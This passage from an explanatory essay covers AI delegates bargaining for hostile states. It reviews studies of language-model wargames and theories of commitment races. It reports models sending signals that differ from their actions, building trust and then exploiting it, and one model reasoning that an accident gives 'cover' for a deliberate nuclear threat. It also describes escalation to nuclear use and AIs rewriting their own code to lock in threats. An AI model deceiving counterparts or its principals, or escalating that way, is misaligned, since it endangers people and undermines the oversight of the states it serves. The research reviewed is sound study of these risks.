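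An honest delegate also needs to recognise lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models often deceive well but are worse at spotting deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to flag Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive. It does this by estimating what each side stands to gain or lose, so it doesn't need to judge sincerity. A's delegate could likewise estimate what would happen to A if B broke its word, and reject deals that would leave A defenceless.

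### Whether a developer's honesty rules should apply

Human negotiators can conceal a lot without lying. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but they generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help it. The official commentary says that people don't ordinarily take a claim about what settlement a party would accept as a statement of material fact. A lawyer for someone selling a car can therefore usually bluff about the client's lowest price, but not about whether the transmission works.

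Diplomats can keep their instructions secret, and international law protects their archives and correspondence. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits deception by letting a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. This remedy is less useful between hostile principals, because no court can reliably make the deceiver give back what it gained.

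AI developers can set stricter rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave this way. Of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, the two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores when only one side knew both sides' limits. The differences were small, though, and the judge, GPT-5.2, was one of the five models tested.

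The main objection to such a rule is that it may bind only one side. B could use a model without the rule, or remove it from a model whose weights B controls, while A's delegate has to tell the truth to an enemy planning an attack. A ban on false statements still seems reasonable if the delegate can refuse to answer. Silence can protect most of what A needs to keep secret, such as troop positions and its lowest acceptable offer. The bargaining experiments also suggest that lying about a price limit gains little. And a delegate that learns to deceive opponents might come to deceive its own government, though Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested only how delegates treated the other side.

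Bluffing is harder to settle, because the lawyers' exception depends on both sides knowing the custom, and two AI delegates from different countries may not share one. If A's delegate says "we can't go below 60" as a customary bluff and B's delegate takes it literally, B may conclude that no deal is possible and prepare for war. A delegate could avoid this by making demands without claiming that they are final.

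## Escalation in simulated crises

Suppose B's delegate mistakes A's bluff for a final refusal, and B moves troops to the border. A's delegate can wait, warn B or recommend moving troops too. Moving troops or threatening to use a new weapon would escalate the conflict by making it more dangerous. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn compared such steps to the rungs of a ladder. His ladder had 44 rungs and rose to all-out nuclear war. A few thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, mattered more than the rest.

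A state escalates deliberately if, for example, it bombs a bridge because it expects its rival to give way. Escalation is accidental if the government ordered a warning shot but a faulty missile hit a barracks. In a spiral, both sides intend each step they take, but neither wants the level of violence they end up with. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that leaders often misread each other's intentions and can become hostile after a harmless start.

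A small error in judging harm is enough to start a spiral of retaliation. Suppose two agents, A and B, each want only to match the other's last step, but each overestimates the harm that step did by 30%. A does 10 units of harm. B sees 13 and does 13 in return, A sees 16.9 and does 16.9, and by the ninth reply the harm has reached 106 units, though both agents still believe they have only been matching each other.

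Escalation can start by accident. If state A's missile malfunctions, state B can't tell and may respond as if the attack were deliberate. Wargames played by language models offer some evidence of how AI delegates would behave in such a crisis.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict. However, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States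 and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their behavior.

Simple instructions can remove much of this escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero lowered the score by 48%.

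The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less. The score also did not measure whether they achieved their aims, so a delegate that gave away everything its principal wanted would have scored very well.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

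The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a signal (the action it announced) and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. Eight concessions ran from −5 to −95, and 0 meant returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Conventional pressure went up to 100, nuclear signalling began at 125, a battlefield nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

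The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level or went higher.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear signalling (125)** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Battlefield nuclear use (450)** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat to destroy cities (850)** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war (1,000)** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95% of games, a figure that many news reports repeated. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that the share of actions at that level was much lower, at most 11% even for the most aggressive model. The 95% figure also covers every action numbered 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, so a model that only made such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons.

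Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies the 25% to actual nuclear use, but Payne's rate for actions at 450 or above is lower, at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (77 of 285 cases). None of these rates measures the effect of the threats, because that depends on how often opponents would have de-escalated anyway.

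No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne found this alarming and suggested that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the rules, is that a side gained nothing by conceding. One unused option included proposing a ceasefire, but the game had no procedure for accepting it and ending the crisis. A side that pulled back lost territory to an opponent that didn't. Payne describes territory as something one side gains only when the other loses it, which makes the game closer to a zero-sum contest than to the dispute between A and B, who would save 40 by agreeing. The game shows how these models fight when they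 can't make a deal, but it doesn't test whether they would still fight if a deal were possible.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20. GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield use in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. With a deadline, its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%.

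In one game over mineral deposits, whichever side held more territory at the end of turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", so it used a battlefield nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

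Waiting makes sense for a losing side if there is always another turn, but not on the last turn. The main reason for restraint also disappears then, because the game ends before the victim can retaliate. A real government that used a nuclear weapon to win a mining concession would still have to deal with the consequences.

The deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than their time limits. In one, the prompt described an imminent enemy nuclear attack and made "decisive nuclear action" a requirement for success. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the instructions were to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the rest of the scenario. The mineral scenario is better evidence for an effect of deadlines, since it involved no threat to national survival and GPT-5.2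 still reached at least 450 in both of its games.

### Signals and actions

Payne counted a signal as matching an action if their numbers were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude did something harsher than it had announced 18% of the time and something milder 11% of the time, while GPT-5.2 was harsher 10% of the time and milder 15%.

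Claude's signals matched 84% of its actions below 200 on the escalation scale, but it went further than it had signaled in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

It is unclear how much of this was deception. In one appendix, Payne writes that neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, but another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the models saw signals only afterwards, a false signal couldn't mislead an opponent about the current move, but it could still affect the opponent's expectations for later turns.

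Some of the gaps between signals and actions were also accidents. In the paper's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 shows restraint for 18 turns, then signals 725 and chooses 725, but a random accident raises its action to 1,000. If the overall rates also count the accidental result instead of the model's choice, they make the models look less truthful than they were.

The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence of deception. After one of its own accidents, Claude wrote that its opponent didn't know the event was accidental and that this might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat.

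### Accidents and all-out war

Once a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the ladder. The model that took the action learned of the accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports 46 accidents in the 21 games.

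If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of causing an accident and two states each take ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Under these rules, even two careful players would probably have an accident in a long nuclear stand-off.

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several battlefield strikes (725) in the other, and the rules raised both choices to all-out war (1,000). Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game in the scenario that warned of an enemy first strike.

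The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action harsher and that each model's totals include them. Payne reports the cause of both wars, but elsewhere writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", which the model's choices don't support. Simulating only accidents that escalate is reasonable, since a missile launched by mistake matters more than one that fails to launch, but counting those accidents as the model's own decisions was wrong. GPT-5.2's choice of 725 was still dangerous, because it left only three rungs between a limited nuclear war and an unlimited one.

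### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about building nuclear weapons, limiting them or stopping others from getting them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

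In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of a model's answers, and almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear force most often, at 1.9%, but also chose no escalation most often, at 58%.

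The models often answered the same escalation prompt inconsistently. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time the five included at least one nuclear option and at least one milder choice. These mixed sets contained 78% of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often. A government that asked DeepSeek only once might get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat that it would not get if it asked again.

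The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the states have different policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, two rivals could buy the same model, and one's delegate could threaten nuclear war more readily than the other's.

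Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A model that avoids forceful options in a crisis may still be uncooperative in negotiations. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer choices somewhat exaggerate such refusals. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

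### Asking in Japanese

Most of these experiments used English, but many governments would instruct a delegate in another language. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models the same question in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

Two imaginary countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are the same every time, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. A nuclear launch wins the game immediately, and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times per language in each of three situations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

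| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing, 10% to 55%** | 97% | 90% |
| **Tied, 30% each** | 93% | 17% |
| **Winning, 55% to 10%** | 40% | 0% |

When Alpha was tied or winning, three Claude models together launched in 52 of 180 English answers but only 5 of 180 Japanese answers. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English answers and 13% of Japanese ones. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most answers in every language.

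In a follow-up experiment using the scenario in which Alpha was winning, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, the rate was 80%, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. But adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, which shows that the original answer was unstable.

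Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing. The Japanese answers did use more moral language, though the word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Japan's history can't explain all the results, because French also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning. But French and Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's rate from 53% to 100%. Translation might also have affected the results, since a Claude model translated the prompts.

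A government that tests an AI delegate in English and then uses it in another language may find the delegate more cautious or more aggressive than it was in the tests.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so differences between models can't explain the contrast in its results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
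| Payne, no deadline | Win a long contest | 17% of games (450 or above) |
| Payne, deadline | Win a contest by a fixed turn | 100% of games (450 or above) |
| Touchent | Choose a last move when a launch guarantees victory | 93–100% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because a low rate per answer can mean a high rate per crisis. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 47% of games would include at least one strike. In a real game the choices aren't independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely.

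The larger difference between the studies is what the models had to achieve. Jensen and colleagues asked the models for a recommendation and kept no score. Payne's game had a winner, and the side that escalated further gained territory. Touchent made a nuclear launch the best move under the rules and attached no penalty to it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Payne's study. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when one state received new battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that state had orders to settle the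 dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets, not from the models. They ran each version of the game only a few times and don't know whether letting the models choose their moves freely also mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effect of the goals from that of the free choice of moves, which would be inexpensive.

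Goals probably don't fully explain escalation, because models with the same goal behave differently. In Touchent's tied game, GPT-5.2 launched every time in English and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities within 16.

The effect of goals on escalation isn't reassuring when the principals are hostile, because governments commonly tell their negotiators to settle a dispute on the government's terms. If A gives its delegate that mandate and a deadline, it comes close to recreating the conditions in which these models escalated most.

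### From simulations to real crises

Payne's 17% for GPT-5.2 without a deadline is one case out of six, and two of those six came from a single game the model played against itself. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with eight out of eight under a deadline. The small sample matters more for rare events. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, which is little evidence of how often it would do so again.

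The models were also playing assigned leaders, one cautious but worried about looking weak, the other unpredictable, dramatic and comfortable with risk. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the roles didn't cause the differences between models, but they could still have made every model more aggressive.

None of the three 2026 studies has a human baseline. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but people playing a game for points might use nuclear weapons too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does compare models with groups of students, in four simulations that include a dispute between the United States and the European Union over Greenland. But the students don't face the consequences that leaders do.

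Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. This objection is weaker when the question is how AI delegates would behave. Their explanation of the results is more worrying. States publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts may therefore have learned the exaggerated threats but not the private doubts.

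A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A delegate that did this in a new crisis could escalate because a similar crisis in its training data had escalated.

Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced most of those in these studies. Real delegates would probably have less authority than the simulated leaders. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, adding that models already advise the people who make such decisions. A delegate's advice can still cause escalation, for example if every option it presents includes a threat.

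The experiments are not enough to estimate how often AI delegates would start a war, but they give a government good reason to test its own delegate repeatedly, with the real mandate and in the language it will use, with and without a deadline.

### Speed and mutual reaction

None of the games tested speed, because the models took turns and each game paused until they replied. Two real AI delegates could exchange moves within seconds. In the spiral described earlier, the harm grew about tenfold in nine replies. Both governments would have more than a week to notice such an escalation if each reply took a day, but only a minute and a half if each took ten seconds.

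Elbaum and Panter similarly argue that AI's ability to act quickly and without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis. Leaders often need to slow events down, imagine how things look to the other side and consider losses that aren't material. Speed could also help, since A's delegate could explain within seconds that a missile had been faulty. But B would have little reason to believe an explanation that A would also give after a deliberate attack.

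The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how automated systems can react to one another faster than people can follow. American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to the joint report of the two federal market regulators, one investor's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts back and forth. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, though nobody had intended a crash.

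The flash crash is only a limited guide to a military crisis because the traders wanted profit and weren't trying to harm one another. The crash was also much easier to stop and repair. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Hostile states can't undo a missile strike, and no comparable body has the power to pause both sides. Each state would have to agree to stop while fearing that the other would use the pause to attack.

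## Commitment races

An AI delegate fast enough to answer a strike within seconds can commit itself irrevocably to a demand just as quickly. Suppose A locks its delegate into refusing any share below 75 and destroys the means of undoing the lock. Without knowing this, B locks its delegate into refusing anything below 55. The demands add up to 130, so the states go to war, and neither government can stop it.

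In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself first so that the other will have to give way. A state can bind itself by appointing a tough delegate and giving up the power to recall it.

An arms race changes what each side would get from war, but binding a delegate does not. If A binds its delegate, war is still worth 40 to A and 20 to B, but A can no longer avoid it by accepting less than 75. If A were only bluffing, it could still settle for 60 when B called the bluff. Ordinary first-mover advantage is also less dangerous than a commitment race. When one of two firms commits to its output first, its rival earns less, but the two don't clash because the rival can see the commitment and adjust. In a commitment race, both sides try to go first, and each may bind itself without knowing what the other has done.

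### Kokotajlo's argument

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applied this idea to advanced AI. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face the choice. If a threat has left such an agent with only bad options, it picks the least bad one.

The first premise is that these agents are what Kokotajlo calls cowards and bullies. They yield to credible threats unless they expect yielding to invite more threats, and they make threats if they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.

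An agent can therefore gain a lot by committing early, because agents that learn of its commitment will adapt to it. The final premise is that this advantage tempts agents to commit while they still know little about one another. Some of their commitments will then be incompatible.

The game of Chicken between A and B shows how strong the temptation can be. If A binds itself to hold firm, it gets 75 when B is still free, because B will learn of the commitment and yield, but only 40 when B has already bound itself. If A waits, it gets 60 when B is free and 45 when B is bound, because A can then yield. If the two cases are equally likely in A's view, A expects 57.5 on average by binding itself and 52.5 by waiting. A should bind itself whenever it thinks B is more than 25% likely to be free, and the same threshold applies to B. So if each side thinks the other is equally likely to be free or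 bound, both bind themselves and go to war.

A worse war would make both sides more careful. If war left A with nothing, A would have to be more than 75% sure that B was free. These figures leave out the chance that B binds itself while A waits, which makes waiting less attractive.

Kokotajlo compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger part of a growing pot or pass. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to claim the money just before the other does. Similarly, agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit sooner. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a big problem in practice, but argued that the stakes justified much more work on it.

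### What it means to be first

Which side commits "first" depends on what each side has learned, not on clock time. Suppose B binds itself in January and A binds itself in March without having heard about it. B gains no advantage from its earlier date, because its commitment could have influenced A's decision only if A had known about it before deciding.

A delegate can give in to a demand that nobody has made yet. If A's delegate studies B's code and predicts that B will insist on 55, it may settle for 45. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that thinking about an opponent's incentives can be enough to reveal its likely move. An agent that fears being exploited like this has a reason to stop thinking and commit at once, when it understands the situation least.

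Slow verification, like ignorance, could lead to incompatible commitments. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before either discovers the clash.

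### Two fair rules that clash

Two sides can also make incompatible commitments when both are trying to be fair. Suppose states A and B share a river that supplies 100 units of water a year. A could use all of it, but B's canal can carry at most 50. Each unit is worth the same to both, and if they can't agree, they sabotage each other's pumps and neither gets any water.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, so it gives 50 to each. B's small canal makes no difference, because it only rules out divisions that Nash's rule would not have chosen.

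Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that changing one of Nash's four conditions leads to a different rule. They kept his conditions about waste, equal treatment and units of measurement, but dropped the one about removing options the parties would not have chosen. Instead, they required that one side's payoff must not fall when its opportunities improve for every payoff the other side might receive.

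The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A could hope for 100 and B for 50. If *f* is the fraction, then

100*f* + 50*f* = 100,

so *f* is 2/3. A gets about 67 and B about 33.

Each rule has a reasonable defence. B can defend the Nash solution by saying that having a small canal is no reason to get less than half the river. A can defend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by replying that an equal split gives B all the water it could use and A only half of what it could use. If each state binds itself to the rule it defends, they demand a total of about 117 units and both get nothing. If they had chosen the opposite rules, they would have demanded only 83. Each state has a reason to prefer the rule that gives it more, so the clash is more likely than if they chose rules at random.

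In Kokotajlo's version, two AIs rewrite their own code to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up in all-out war, although each changed its code only to protect itself.

The two rules sometimes agree. In the territorial dispute, each state could gain at most 40 compared with war, so both rules give 60–40. They can disagree when one side's maximum possible gain is larger than the other's, which is common between states that differ in size or needs.

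### Reputation and repeated dealings

A child who hands over lunch money to a bully may face more demands the next day, so even a purely self-interested child has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation prevents most such threats in ordinary life, but it may not when the stakes are very high or an agent expects few later encounters. Repeated dealings can also support many different ways to divide the gains, so the sides may still race to settle which one they use.

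*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) shows more exactly when repetition helps. In each round, two players divide something. Each can stay flexible or give up a little of their payoff to commit to a share. If their commitments clash, they both lose that round's gains. If both stay flexible, they use an existing split.

In a single round, a player who commits will always demand everything. Suppose the existing split is 60–40. A won't take the trouble to commit to 60 or less, and B won't take the trouble to commit to 40 or less, because staying flexible would serve each at least as well. If both commit, their demands therefore add up to more than 100 and clash. Demanding less than everything wouldn't prevent the clash, and it would win less if the other player stayed flexible.

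The result changes if each division becomes the existing split for the next round. A player who gives in then sets a precedent that makes later bargaining harder. Pei proves that if players are patient and lose little by making a commitment, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every round. There are also equilibria with frequent clashes, so repetition makes fair behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model also assumes that the players can always meet again after a clash, which is usually true of two trading firms but might not be true of two states that fight a nuclear war.

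Some people doubt that AIs would make such threats because people seldom do today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could change its own code to make a devastating commitment that no person could be relied on to keep. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet others that would exploit a reputation for weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can stop them, as is already the case for hostile states and firms.

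### Whether capable agents would avoid the trap

One objection is that if people can foresee a clash between two fairness rules, a very capable AI should foresee it too. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may act on an AI before it is wise enough to resist. Another objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

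Soto adds that greater intelligence helps less when the opponent has it too. A better chess program will beat a human more easily, but won't find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Two very capable delegates may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

A common proposal is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject offers more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that this solves the problem only under strong assumptions, such as that nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy. But even agents with the same ideals of rational choice might understand a dispute differently or have learned to bargain against different opponents.

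The opponent might instead see the fair commitment and respond sensibly to it. DiGiovanni sees no reason to count on this, because the fair agent itself refuses to adapt to unfair demands. An opponent can reason the same way and commit to a large demand, since it may expect many agents to give in to a demand that never changes.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that an agent could see from its opponent's code that the opponent would refuse a high demand. DiGiovanni answered that an agent planning to commit to a high demand could use the same argument, by expecting others to see its commitment and adapt. Programs that read each other's code can make promises conditional on the other's promise. This helps when both sides want the same deal, but it doesn't determine which of two good deals they should choose.

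DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But DiGiovanni objects to treating this as certain, because early AIs may have to bargain over high stakes before they have thought much about commitment races, and their developers may already have locked in poor choices. For example, DiGiovanni would advise against training an AI to make fair demands without other protection.

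### How hard it is to commit

A delegate can win a commitment race only if it can bind itself and convince its opponent that it has. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reviews the usual methods and finds weaknesses in all of them. Contracts can't cover every situation, and enforcing them is expensive. Reputation works only if others can monitor what an agent does and the agent cares enough about the future. Agents can show each other their code, but they may be unable to inspect all of it, or either may change its own code afterwards.

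These difficulties weaken the case for committing early, especially between states, because governments can usually overrule their delegates. Kokotajlo expects commitment to become easier for advanced AI. Until it does, a state may find it easier to bind itself than to prove that it has, so it may risk a war for no advantage.

People may be lucky that they find it so hard to commit. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to commit to that, she could have died.

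### Updateless decision theory

An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it received new information, even if another action looks better afterwards. Soto illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, you get $1,000 only if a good predictor expects that you would have paid $100 on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay on heads is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you money. An updateless agent pays anyway, even if it never promised to.

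Updateless agents can still make incompatible commitments. Some people conclude that these agents have no need to race, because they can take their time and then act as a wiser version of their earlier self would have wanted to commit. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked an obvious compromise. But an updateless agent also ignores what it learns about its opponent's demand if responding would weaken its bargaining position, so two such agents are effectively playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. If each started out expecting the other to yield, both hold firm. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could easily convince each other that they were updateless.

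In the comments on Soto's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent need never avoid learning anything, because it can decide in advance how to use what it learns. Soto agreed but replied that the agent must still decide which information may affect its actions. If agent A's choice depends on what its rival B does, A can avoid a war by yielding, but B can exploit this. If A's choice doesn't depend on what B does, A is harder to exploit but can't avoid a war once B has committed. The better choice depends on A's initial beliefs about B, and two agents with different initial beliefs can make choices that clash. The dispute remains open, but updatelessness alone doesn't guarantee that two rival delegates will choose the same deal.

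### Commitments that can be revoked

One proposed fix, the Boomerang protocol, gives each side time to take a commitment back. In the game of Chicken, a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The protocol is named for a wheel that comes back, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared register that both sides trust, such as a blockchain or an international body. It works as follows:

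1. A side publishes a commitment in the register, which notes the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as a day.
2. Before the day is over, the side submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The seal is a hash, a code that anyone can later check against the decision but can't use to work out what it was.
3. After the day has passed, the side reveals its decision, and the register checks it against the hash.
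4. A side may make its decision depend on another side's decision only if the other side's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose A publishes a commitment to hold firm at 9:00, and B publishes the same commitment at 9:01 before seeing A's. Without the protocol, they would now be heading for war, but the protocol gives B almost a day to notice the clash. B submits a decision to withdraw if A keeps its commitment. Because B's commitment becomes binding later, A can't make its decision depend on B's, so A decides to keep its commitment. B's commitment lapses, and the states settle at 75–25.

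The decisions must stay secret until the period ends. Otherwise A could immediately prove that it had decided to hold firm, and the sides would race to do that instead. The protocol discourages this by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets A make its decision depend on B's later one, so the two sides can replace a hasty arrangement with a deal that suits both better.

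The protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, but a near-tie no longer has to end in war. The protocol can fail if B refuses to withdraw, either to frighten A or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. DiGiovanni identifies a related problem with commitments that a side will revoke when demands clash. If A knows that B will back down, A has a reason to demand more, so B may prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

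Hostile states could also commit outside the register, for example by passing a law or giving a military commander orders that nobody can cancel. The protocol helps only if these other commitments are less convincing or harder to make than registered ones. That seems more plausible for firms trading on a shared digital platform than for states preparing for war.

### Smaller losses for small overlaps

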